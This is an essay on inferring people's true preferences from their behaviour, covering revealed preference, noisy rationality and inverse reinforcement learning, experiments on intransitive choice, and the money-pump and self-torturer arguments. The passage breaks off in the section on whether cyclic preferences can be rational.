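# Irrational and Intransitive Preferences, and the Problem of Inferring What a Person Really Wants

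## How wants are inferred from behaviour, and what the inference assumes

People work out what others want largely by watching what they do. Economists infer wants from purchases, social media recommender systems infer them from clicks and viewing times, and some methods for training AI systems infer them from examples of human behaviour. The inference is easy when a person knows what she wants and acts on it, but hard when her choices contradict one another, when she acts against her own judgement, or when she is wrong about her own motives. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied these failures and looked for ways to correct for them.

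A woman who smokes every day and says she wants to quit may simply want to smoke, and talk of quitting only to placate people who disapprove. She may want to quit but give in whenever the craving comes. Or she may mistakenly believe she wants to quit, because she likes to think of herself as someone who is about to stop. A complete record of her purchases and remarks could be the same in all three cases. Yet a friend who wanted to help would leave her alone in the first case and hide her cigarettes in the second, and might not know what to do in the third.

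### Preferences, and when a number can stand for them

"Want" is a loose word, and most of the theory uses a narrower one, "preference", which means a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) contrasts it with notions such as "good" or "desired", which apply to one thing at a time. A smoker can desire both a cigarette and healthy lungs, but her preference is for whichever she ranks higher when she cannot have both. A preference is also distinct from the choice it may cause.

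Economists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, a person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. These conditions are useful because together they let economists assign a number to each option. A utility function u represents a person's preferences if u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B.

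The smoker's choice between quitting, cutting down to one cigarette a day and carrying on shows why both conditions matter. If she ranks the options in that order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −4, because only the order counts. Without completeness, she might be unable to say how quitting compares with cutting down, yet not think them equally good. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so any values of u for these options would imply an indifference or a preference that she does not have. Without transitivity, she might prefer quitting to cutting down, cutting down to carrying on, and carrying on to quitting. Then u(quit) > u(cut down) > u(carry on) > u(quit), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. For a finite list of options, the two conditions are also sufficient, because scoring each option by the number of options, itself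 included, that she ranks no higher than it puts the scores in the right order.

An observer can easily assume completeness without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Some such gaps are resolved by more information or thought, some could be resolved in several ways, and some may never be resolved. But a person who has to act will still choose one option, and an observer who assumes completeness will infer a ranking from that choice even if the person has none.

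### Reading preferences off choices

Economists once explained choice mainly by the pursuit of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that economics should use rankings instead. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and to define preferences in terms of choices. His proposal led to the method of revealed preference, in which economists infer a person's preferences from her choices by assuming that she chooses what she prefers.

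That only works if the choices are consistent, and Samuelson's test for this became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks X from a menu that also contains Y, she must not pick Y from any other menu that contains X. Suppose a kiosk sells cigarettes and nicotine gum, and the smoker buys cigarettes. The shop next door sells cigarettes, gum and nicotine patches at the same prices. She can buy cigarettes or patches there without breaking the axiom. If she buys gum, she breaks it, because she has already chosen cigarettes when gum was available.

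The weak axiom compares two options at a time, so it can miss a cycle. If an observer sees only that a person takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, the person has not reversed herself on any pair. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out such cycles by adding a single requirement to the weak axiom, that the revealed ranking be transitive, as the paper *Transitivity of preferences* explains. With it, according to Beck (2024) in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Houthakker showed that restrictions on observable choices could yield everything that utility theory implied about consumer demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now use these tools to predict what a person would choose elsewhere, by fitting a utility function to the choices they have observed.

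Even the weak axiom can't be applied without assumptions about what a person cares about. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl and has no dessert. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. In another, a visitor stays for tea rather than go home, but leaves the next time, when his friend offers tea or cocaine. Both people violate the axiom, though neither is confused. Treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options restores consistency, but an observer has to know that manners matter to the guest before drawing that distinction. The economist Amartya Sen concluded more generally, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

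### Why a choice does not reveal a preference by itself

Sen had been attacking the method for two decades by then, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). *Recommended Selves*, by the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), illustrates the point with a smoker. Someone who sees her light up cannot tell whether she is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen proposed drawing on "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". Discussion should help to distinguish a smoker who wants to smoke from one who gives in, provided she is candid. It helps much less if she has misled herself, because even a candid answer will then reflect her self-deception.

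Brown applies the argument to social media, where software makes the same inference on a huge scale. In a simplified formula for ranking posts, a predicted "like" has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and expected viewing time also adds to the score. But a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or he may stop for the same twelve seconds while thinking them a waste of time, watching out of dislike, or listening to his spouse, who has started talking to him.

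The philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed a further objection, that choice results from preference and belief together. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Similarly, the smoker may believe that after twenty years the damage is done and quitting would gain her nothing. If a doctor persuades her otherwise and she stops, her beliefs have changed, but she still ranks health above cigarettes, as she did before. An observer cannot easily infer her beliefs from her behaviour first, because that requires knowing her preferences. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. In his view, its defenders had mistaken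 a legitimate concern, that economics should be testable, for a demand to avoid all reference to subjective states.

Some who still defend the method say that a preference, in economics, is just a pattern in choice, so there is nothing behind the choices to infer. The philosopher Johanna Thoma answers the objection from belief by including the belief in the description of the option, so that Sam chose "what she took to be avocado cream". Francesco Guala had already objected that such moves bring back the psychological concepts the approach was meant to eliminate. Beck uses an example of Thoma's to raise a difficulty about prediction. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to keep calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days can summarise her choices perfectly with a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea, but will wrongly expect her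 to drink coffee before her next important meeting.

The definition may be harmless for economists who want a compact description of market behaviour, but it doesn't help with the smoker. If "she prefers to smoke" means only that she smokes, all three accounts of her agree that she prefers to smoke, and we still have to ask what she wants, using some word other than "prefers".

### Allowing for random error

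Nobody's choices are perfectly consistent. If the smoker lights up at 95 work breaks out of 100 and abstains at the other five, the weak axiom is already broken, though her general tendency is plain. Many models therefore assume noisy rationality: a person chooses better options more often, and her errors are random, with no systematic ones among them. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

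P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

Here u(a) is the value of action a to the person, the sum runs over all the actions b open to her, and β measures how closely her choices follow value. When β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. Suppose smoking at a break is worth 2 to her and abstaining is worth 1. With β = 1 she smokes with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3 the probability is about 0.95.

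An observer runs the calculation backwards. Smoking at 95 breaks out of 100 means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so β times the difference in value must be about 2.94. The record determines only this product, so a large difference in value with erratic choice fits it as well as a small difference with careful choice. For any positive β, the observer concludes that the smoker values smoking more than not smoking. This inference can fail if her errors are not random. If she wants to quit but gives in to craving at 19 breaks out of 20, the calculation treats her systematic lapses as evidence of a strong preference for smoking.

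In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) had people play games and repeatedly state what they expected their opponents to do, without any feedback in between. Most people's stated beliefs varied at random from one occasion to the next. Noise in actions and noise in beliefs both helped to explain the play, but the subjects also departed systematically from the assumptions of the models tested. The experiment studied games rather than choices like smoking, but its results fit badly with an inference that takes beliefs as fixed and attributes every deviation to random error in action.

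Computer scientists call their version of this backwards calculation inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function gives each state and action a numerical value. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), describe the inverse problem as "extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". A researcher might record an expert moving a robotic arm and have an algorithm search for a reward function under which those movements would be the best ones. Versions that assume noisy rationality search instead for a reward function that makes the recorded movements probable. Either way, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour, since it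 makes no action better than another. To choose among the candidates, as Gabriel notes, a researcher may have to make controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour alone does not show which actions were errors and which reflected wants. Observations are also scarce where they may matter most, for instance in emergencies, which few people ever face.

### Four senses of "really wants"

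Better methods of inference would not settle what we should be trying to infer. In a 1977 passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he does. A person with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Much of the disagreement about what the smoker "really wants" comes from failing to make distinctions like these.

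In one sense, what a smoker wants is what she chooses, which is cigarettes, and in another it is what she judges best, all things considered. If she wants to quit but gives in to the urge to smoke, what she judges best is quitting, and the main evidence for that is what she says.

What would satisfy her in experience can differ from both. She may judge it best to quit and then be miserable for years, or dread quitting and find after two months that she hardly thinks of cigarettes. Some theories identify a person's welfare with this kind of satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standing objection that people can be happy while oppressed or deprived. This is a reason not to let satisfaction alone settle the matter.

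Finally, we can consider what she would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson described such "ideally considered" preferences as those a person would have after thorough, calm deliberation, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. They can differ from her present judgement, which may rest on a false belief or a bad mood. Harry Frankfurt wrote about a related idea, the second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that want and would rather be a painter.

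The differences matter in practice because someone has to pick one of these as the target. Gabriel treats revealed preferences, informed preferences and well-being as separate goals for the design of AI systems. An assistant built to serve the smoker's revealed preferences would reorder her cigarettes. One built to serve her informed preferences would first have to correct the preferences it observed, and Gabriel points out that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. The corrected preferences might not favour quitting, either. Full information and sound reasoning are compatible with almost any aim, including a harmful one, so she could understand the risks perfectly well and still prefer to smoke.

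## Intransitive preferences and the evidence that people have them

The smoker who preferred quitting to cutting down, cutting down to carrying on, and carrying on to quitting had a preference cycle. Suppose a friend who knows only her answers offers her the three options two at a time over a few weeks. If her answers form the same cycle, he can't yet conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

She may have misheard one of the questions or answered it carelessly. She may also have changed her mind. Perhaps she ranked quitting first when he began and last after a terrible week at work, so that each answer fitted a transitive ranking she held at the time. Or she may not care which of the three she does. If she has to name one anyway, she may as well toss a coin for each question, which will produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

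Preferences can also be intransitive when options are hard to tell apart. Suppose a smoker tries ten blends of tobacco, each very slightly milder than the last. She can't taste the difference between neighbours and is indifferent between them, but she can tell the first from the tenth and prefers the first. This breaks transitivity because she ranks each blend at least as high as the one before it but ranks the tenth below the first. She never prefers a milder blend to a stronger one, so her preferences don't form a cycle.

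A single round of intransitive answers could result from error, a change of mind or indifference. Researchers therefore give the same person the same choices many times, and much of the dispute about intransitive preferences is over what they can conclude from how often the person picks each option.

### Tversky's five lotteries

The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce preference cycles, starting from a rule of thumb that could lead a sensible person into one. In his example, an employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, she picks the higher scorer. Otherwise she treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. The person compares options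 on the most important attribute first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, but ignores any difference below a threshold and moves on to the next attribute.

He built five lotteries around the rule. Each pays a sum of money or nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
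| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of 2/24 or less. The chances for a and b differ by 1/24, so she ignores the difference and takes a for its higher payoff. The chances for b and d differ by 2/24, so she ignores that difference too and takes b. But the chances for a and d differ by 3/24, so she takes d for its better chance. She has chosen a over b, b over d, and d over a, because two differences that she ignores add up to one that she doesn't. If she instead ignored differences of 3/24 or less, she would choose a over b, b over e, and e over a.

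Tversky printed the payoffs as figures but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. In a preliminary session, he offered eighteen Harvard undergraduates each neighbouring pair, and the extreme pair a and e, three times. He kept the eight who took the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the lotteries in every pair a total of 20 times, with other lotteries mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. They also played some of their chosen lotteries for real money.

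Six of the eight participants made majority choices that formed a cycle, and five of them violated transitivity significantly by Tversky's statistical test. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted. His first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. An observer who saw only those choices and applied the usual formula for noisy rationality would add up the four advantages and expect this participant to choose a over e more than 99% of the time. The participant chose a over e 15% of the time.

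Asking the participants would not have revealed the intransitivity. One of them described the rule to Tversky almost exactly, saying that he picked the higher payoff when two lotteries were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

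The spacing of the lotteries made a large difference. Of 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with the lotteries above, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the payoffs. He wanted to know whether anyone's choices could form reliable cycles, and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general.

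### What choice frequencies can rule out

Write p(a,b) for the probability that a person picks a when offered a and b. Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

if p(a,b) ≥ ½ and p(b,c) ≥ ½, then p(a,c) ≥ ½

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that a person who usually picks A over B and B over C also usually picks A over C. A person with one fixed, transitive ranking who errs less than half the time on every pair will satisfy it, because she usually picks the option she prefers. So will anyone whose choices fit the formula for noisy rationality. A violation rules out both descriptions, but the person may have changed her mind between choices.

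A person's majority choices can form a cycle even when every single choice comes from a transitive ranking. *Transitivity of preferences*, by the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, gives the example of a dissertation adviser who meets her student three times a week. The student always offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She picks whichever is closer to the building where she is teaching that day, which ranks the places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

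To allow for people like her, the three psychologists use a different condition, the triangle inequality:

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1

The triangle inequality follows from transitivity. On any one occasion, score 1 if the person ranks a above b, add 1 if she ranks b above c, and subtract 1 if she ranks a above c. If the first two hold, transitivity guarantees the third, and the total is 1. If at most one of the first two holds, the total can't exceed 1. So however often she moves from one transitive ranking to another, her average score can't exceed 1. The adviser's score is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or exactly 1. A colleague of hers picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His score is 1.1, so no teaching timetable that moved him between transitive rankings could explain his choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. With up to five options and no way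 to express indifference, the triangle inequalities are a complete test, because some mixture of transitive rankings will account for any choice probabilities that satisfy them all.

But the triangle inequality doesn't allow for error, so someone with transitive preferences can violate it by making mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person with a single fixed ranking who chooses wrongly 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% of the time on the third. Her choices have the same frequencies as the colleague's. Passing the tests doesn't establish transitivity either. Birnbaum imagines someone who spends a third of the time in one preference cycle, a third in the reverse cycle, and a third with the transitive ranking abc. Then p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) all equal 2/3, and the choices satisfy both conditions even though the preferences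 are cyclic two thirds of the time.

### The dispute over Tversky's data

Tversky had also tested for significance using a standard chi-square distribution, which is not valid when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the data fall just outside their boundary. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with a corrected test and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of the eight participants. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

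They then asked whether mixtures of transitive rankings could explain Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so clearly, and another was borderline. The participant with the clear violation chose d over e all 20 times and a over d 12 times out of 20. If every choice came from a transitive ranking, this participant would have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time, but did so only 25% of the time.

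Tversky had picked his eight participants because they tended to make cyclic choices, so *Transitivity of preferences* also reports a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. The experiment used Tversky's lotteries with payoffs raised to 2007 prices, and each student again chose 20 times between every pair. Only one student violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both with these lotteries and with others of equal expected value. No student did when the prizes were goods such as coffees and paperbacks. The paper concludes that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. It adds that forcing people to choose can produce false evidence of intransitivity, because someone who is indifferent will pick each option about half the time, and small fluctuations can then make the majority choices form a cycle.

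Those tests checked only whether the data were compatible with transitivity, and data from 20 choices per pair are compatible with many hypotheses. In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober instead used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. They compared each transitive model with a model that allows any choice frequencies. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that the comparison gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants and against the triangle inequality for three.

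Ranyard and colleagues later reanalysed Tversky's experiment together with four replications, covering 116 people, including 26 whom the original researchers had screened out. A more accurate version of Iverson and Falmagne's test raised their count from one violator to three. The new analysis also casts doubt on whether people's choices follow a lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard and colleagues fitted a model in which the influence of the higher payoff weakens steadily as two lotteries get further apart, with no sharp threshold. For Tversky's first participant, the model gives probabilities of 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of taking the higher payoff when the lotteries are one, two, three and four steps apart. The observed averages were 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%. Among people whose choices favoured an intransitive model, the gradual model fitted far more of them than a threshold model did.

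For 41 of the 116 people, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity, and for 26 of those 41 it also violated the triangle inequality. The strongest evidence that these patterns are systematic is that, in four of the studies, researchers could use some of a person's choices to predict whether the rest would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The data strongly supported a model with such violations for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show them, but for only 5 of 31 others. Careless errors and random choices made out of indifference would not carry over from one set of choices to another. A habit of switching among several transitive rankings might, so the result is stronger evidence against error and indifference than against changes of mind.

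### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum tries to measure error directly. He presents each choice twice within a short session, with other choices in between, and assumes that a person's true preferences may change between sessions but not within one. If the two answers differ, one of them must be an error. When the error rate for a pair is e, the answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who contradicts herself 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%. He then uses the error rate for each pair to estimate how often the person held each possible pattern of true preferences, including the cyclic ones.

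His lotteries came from an earlier experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, and each has three equally likely prizes. In one set, X pays 15, 15 or 3 pounds, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will take X over Y, since X pays more two times in three. She will take Y over Z for the same reason. But Z pays more than X five times in nine, so she will take Z over X.

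Twenty-two people made each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their preferences between sessions. This supports the idea that people move between rankings, but it undermines the statistics in *Transitivity of preferences*, which treat repeated choices as independent. *Risky decision making* used the same kind of error model to test for cycles that a different mechanism should produce, and found very few truly intransitive participants, if any.

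### Evidence from response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a working paper by the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), uses the time people take over each choice to help tell intransitive preferences from error or near-indifference. When two options are close in value, people choose more slowly and make more errors. So if a circle of choices came from either of these, at least one choice in it should be slow.

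They applied this idea to two existing sets of lottery choices. In the first, Davis-Stober and two colleagues had 60 people make 960 choices each. In the second, Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose 20 times between each pair of five lotteries while in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below her overall median. Of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity, 54% in the first set and 90% in the second consisted entirely of fast choices. The second set is also one of the four replications in the reanalysis by Ranyard and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

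That count was only a rough illustration, and their formal test is stricter. It concludes that a person prefers x to y if, for every time t,

p(x,y) · F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) · F(y,x)(t)

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of her x choices that she made within time t. In other words, whatever deadline one sets, she had chosen x at least as often as y by then. To see why this is informative, think of each choice as the result of a momentary leaning towards x or y, with stronger leanings producing faster choices. Her preference is her average leaning. If x is ahead at every deadline, then leanings towards x of any given strength or more are at least as common as equally strong leanings towards y, and the average can't favour y.

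The method also deals with changes of mind. If a person's utilities vary between occasions, her average leaning between two options is the difference between their average utilities. Those averages are numbers, so the preferences based on them can't form a cycle.

Two people from the scanner experiment show how the test works. The majority choices of both formed a cycle, so both violated weak stochastic transitivity. One had majorities of 65%, 90% and 60% and passed the test on all three pairs, so her cycle counts as genuine. The other had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60% but failed the test on the last pair, so whether her cycle is genuine remains open.

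The test settled every preference in 21% of all the loops of options examined in the first set and 54% in the second. The researchers call such a loop a "revealed cycle", a confusing term because most of these loops were transitive. On average, 19% of a person's revealed cycles in the first set and 14% in the second were intransitive, with individuals ranging from 0% to 50%. In the most common intransitive cycles, people accepted a series of small cuts in payoff for slightly better odds, then gave up a large amount of probability to get the high payoff back. This differs from Tversky's pattern.

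According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, no model that combines transitive preferences with noise can produce these cycles. The claim depends on their assumptions that errors average out to zero and that faster choices reflect stronger preferences in the same way for both options. Someone who chooses the larger sum by reflex, but the better odds only after some thought, would appear to strongly prefer the larger sum.

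### How common genuine cycles are

A minority of people seem to have genuine cycles when they choose between lotteries designed to produce them. In Birnbaum's study it was seven of 22 people, about a third. In the reanalysis by Ranyard and colleagues, the best model for 22% of people broke both conditions. That figure could be somewhat too high, since errors and changing rankings together can break both conditions, or too low, since it treats everyone the original researchers screened out as transitive. Even people who have cycles are transitive in most of their choices.

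Cycles look much rarer outside such lotteries. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) examines choices among many goods and finds that only 7.7% of inconsistencies depended on intransitivity, while the rest already broke the weak axiom. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a test of moral preferences, all 28 participants were consistent with a single transitive ranking and some noise.

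How the options are displayed also affects whether people choose transitively. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that used the strict statistical method of Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober and still found violations of transitivity. But people were transitive much more often when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole. The same person may choose intransitively when she compares lotteries attribute by attribute, as Tversky's cards encouraged, but may rank them consistently if she first forms an overall impression of each one.

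## Whether an intransitive preference is a mistake

Suppose repeated testing has convinced an observer that a person's preference cycle is genuine. If he wants a single ranking of her options, he must overrule at least one of her preferences. That is reasonable if the cycle is an error, but otherwise he will be attributing to her a preference she doesn't have. According to the best-known argument that every cycle is an error, someone with cyclic preferences will pay to end up where she started.

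### The money pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job offer in 1955. A dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. She starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She then has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

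Concluding from this story that her preferences are irrational requires several premises. One is that anyone who prefers X to Y would give up at least some small amount to get X. Otherwise, she could keep both her cyclic preferences and her money by never paying for a swap. Another is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. A third is that preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

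If the candidate knows the dean's plan, she can avoid paying to end up back where she started, because she can reason backwards from his last offer. If she holds B when he makes that offer, she will pay for A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with A and $60 down, while refusing it would leave her with C and $20 down. She prefers C to A, so she refuses. She has then paid $20 for a contract she likes better than the one she started with, which is an ordinary purchase.

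Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let her keep A and end the conversation. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to exchange A for C at no charge. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for nothing. The candidate knows all this and reasons backwards as before. At the last offer she would take C, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between A for $20 and B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so this time her foresight leads her to pay for a contract she could have kept by saying no three times. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning could cost her more than $1,000,000, provided small sums don't disturb her preferences.

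She might resolve to say no three times. Gustafsson replies that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, and at the last offer she can still have C, which she prefers to A. To keep her resolution she would have to choose what she likes less. If making the resolution changes her preferences so that she now prefers A to C, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests something was wrong with them. She might also care about keeping her resolutions. He answers that it's irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake. This is the least convincing of his replies, because many people take pride in doing what they resolved to do, and a smoker who is trying to quit may depend on it. He concedes that he is restricting what people may rationally care about, as well as how their preferences must fit together.

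Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, objects that rational people can be exploited. If the candidate has good reasons for each of her three preferences, her vulnerability to exploitation by the dean is a misfortune that comes with them. Calling it irrational assumes that she should have had transitive preferences, which is the point in dispute. Baumann adds that an exploiter could just as easily pump money out of someone who is indifferent between neighbouring options in a series but not between its ends, and many philosophers accept that kind of indifference as rational. Gustafsson does not, because he thinks rationality requires both preference and indifference to be transitive.

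Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that the candidate can't rationally keep all three preferences. An observer can't use it to work out which one is mistaken.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a cycle that seems to arise from ordinary preferences. A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. In the version that White (2017) discusses, its dial runs from 0, where she feels nothing, to 1000, where the pain is terrible. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. At each setting someone offers her, say, $100,000 to turn the dial up by one, and she can never turn it back. Every offer looks worth taking. But if she takes all of them, she will have $100 million and be in so much pain that she would gladly return the money to go back to 0. Her preferences form a cycle because she prefers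 each setting, with its payment, to the one before, but prefers 0 to 1000.

The smoker who couldn't tell neighbouring blends of tobacco apart had no cycle of preferences, because she was indifferent at each step. Paying her for each step turns that indifference into preference and completes the cycle. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find a similar pattern in people who smoke without being paid. Many smokers think the pleasure of a lifetime's smoking isn't worth an early death, yet they always prefer to smoke the next cigarette, because one more will hardly make a difference.

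Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think the self-torturer has made a mistake. Suppose she tries out the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. She will describe 0 and 1000 differently, so somewhere in between there must be two neighbouring settings where the frequencies of her descriptions differ at least slightly. She might call one of them "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96%. This is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more on average. If she took such differences into account, she would reach a point where another $100,000 no longer made up for the extra pain.

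Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the smokers' version of the puzzle can arise with no hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette carries an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing cancer. Smoking twenty a day for 40 years would then make cancer about 95% likely. If every cigarette is equally pleasant, every choice is exactly like the last, so under the standard theory, a person with stable preferences must smoke all of them or none. Yet someone who smokes a few and then quits, before the risk builds up, doesn't seem irrational. They also imagine Barry, who has mild chronic back pain and is offered $100,000, just once, for an injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems he should accept. But if a particular step on the dial is a bad bargain for the self-torturer, it would also be a bad bargain for Barry if his pain were at that level.

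Their own diagnosis is that the self-torturer has two vague projects, to live a life relatively free of pain and to make enough money. A vague project takes many small acts, none of which is necessary or sufficient to complete it. An author writing a book, for example, can always read one more newspaper article and still finish, but if she does so every time she feels like it, she never will. She has to write often enough, but not at any particular moment. So a pattern of acts can be irrational even though none of the acts in it is. The self-torturer likewise has to stop at some setting that leaves her with enough money and tolerable pain, but no single setting is the right one.

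Other philosophers, including Michael Bratman, recommend choosing a setting in advance, say 25, and sticking to it. If she breaks her plan at 25, Bratman argues, she has little reason to expect to stop before 1000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that if she goes on to 26 and stops there, she is $100,000 richer and feels no different, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

Critics doubt that vagueness explains the puzzle. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. A person wants less pain, not some roughly acceptable amount of it. If so, she has a reason to count every small increase, as Arntzenius and McCarthy recommend. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the vague-projects account doesn't separate the puzzle from the paradox of the heap. Taking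 one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this enough times leaves a single grain. If the self-torturer's reasoning has the same flaw, her case gives us no reason to revise the standard theory of rational choice.

An observer's conclusions depend on who is right. If the self-torturer stops at 25, the standard theory implies that the next increase in pain mattered at least as much to her as $100,000. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, it need not have mattered that much, and she would have taken that step if it had been the only one offered. Similarly, a woman who has chosen the next cigarette every day for twenty years hasn't shown that she prefers twenty years of smoking to having quit at the start.

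### Whether some cycles are rational

Rachels (1998) and Larry Temkin have challenged transitivity more directly, by arguing that "better than" may itself be cyclic, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If so, a person who always preferred the better option would have cyclic preferences. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes one of Rachels's examples, which begins with a year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that, and so on down to 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each step seems to be a change for the worse, because the pain lasts a hundred times as long and is only slightly less intense. Yet the year of agony seems worse than any amount of mild pain.

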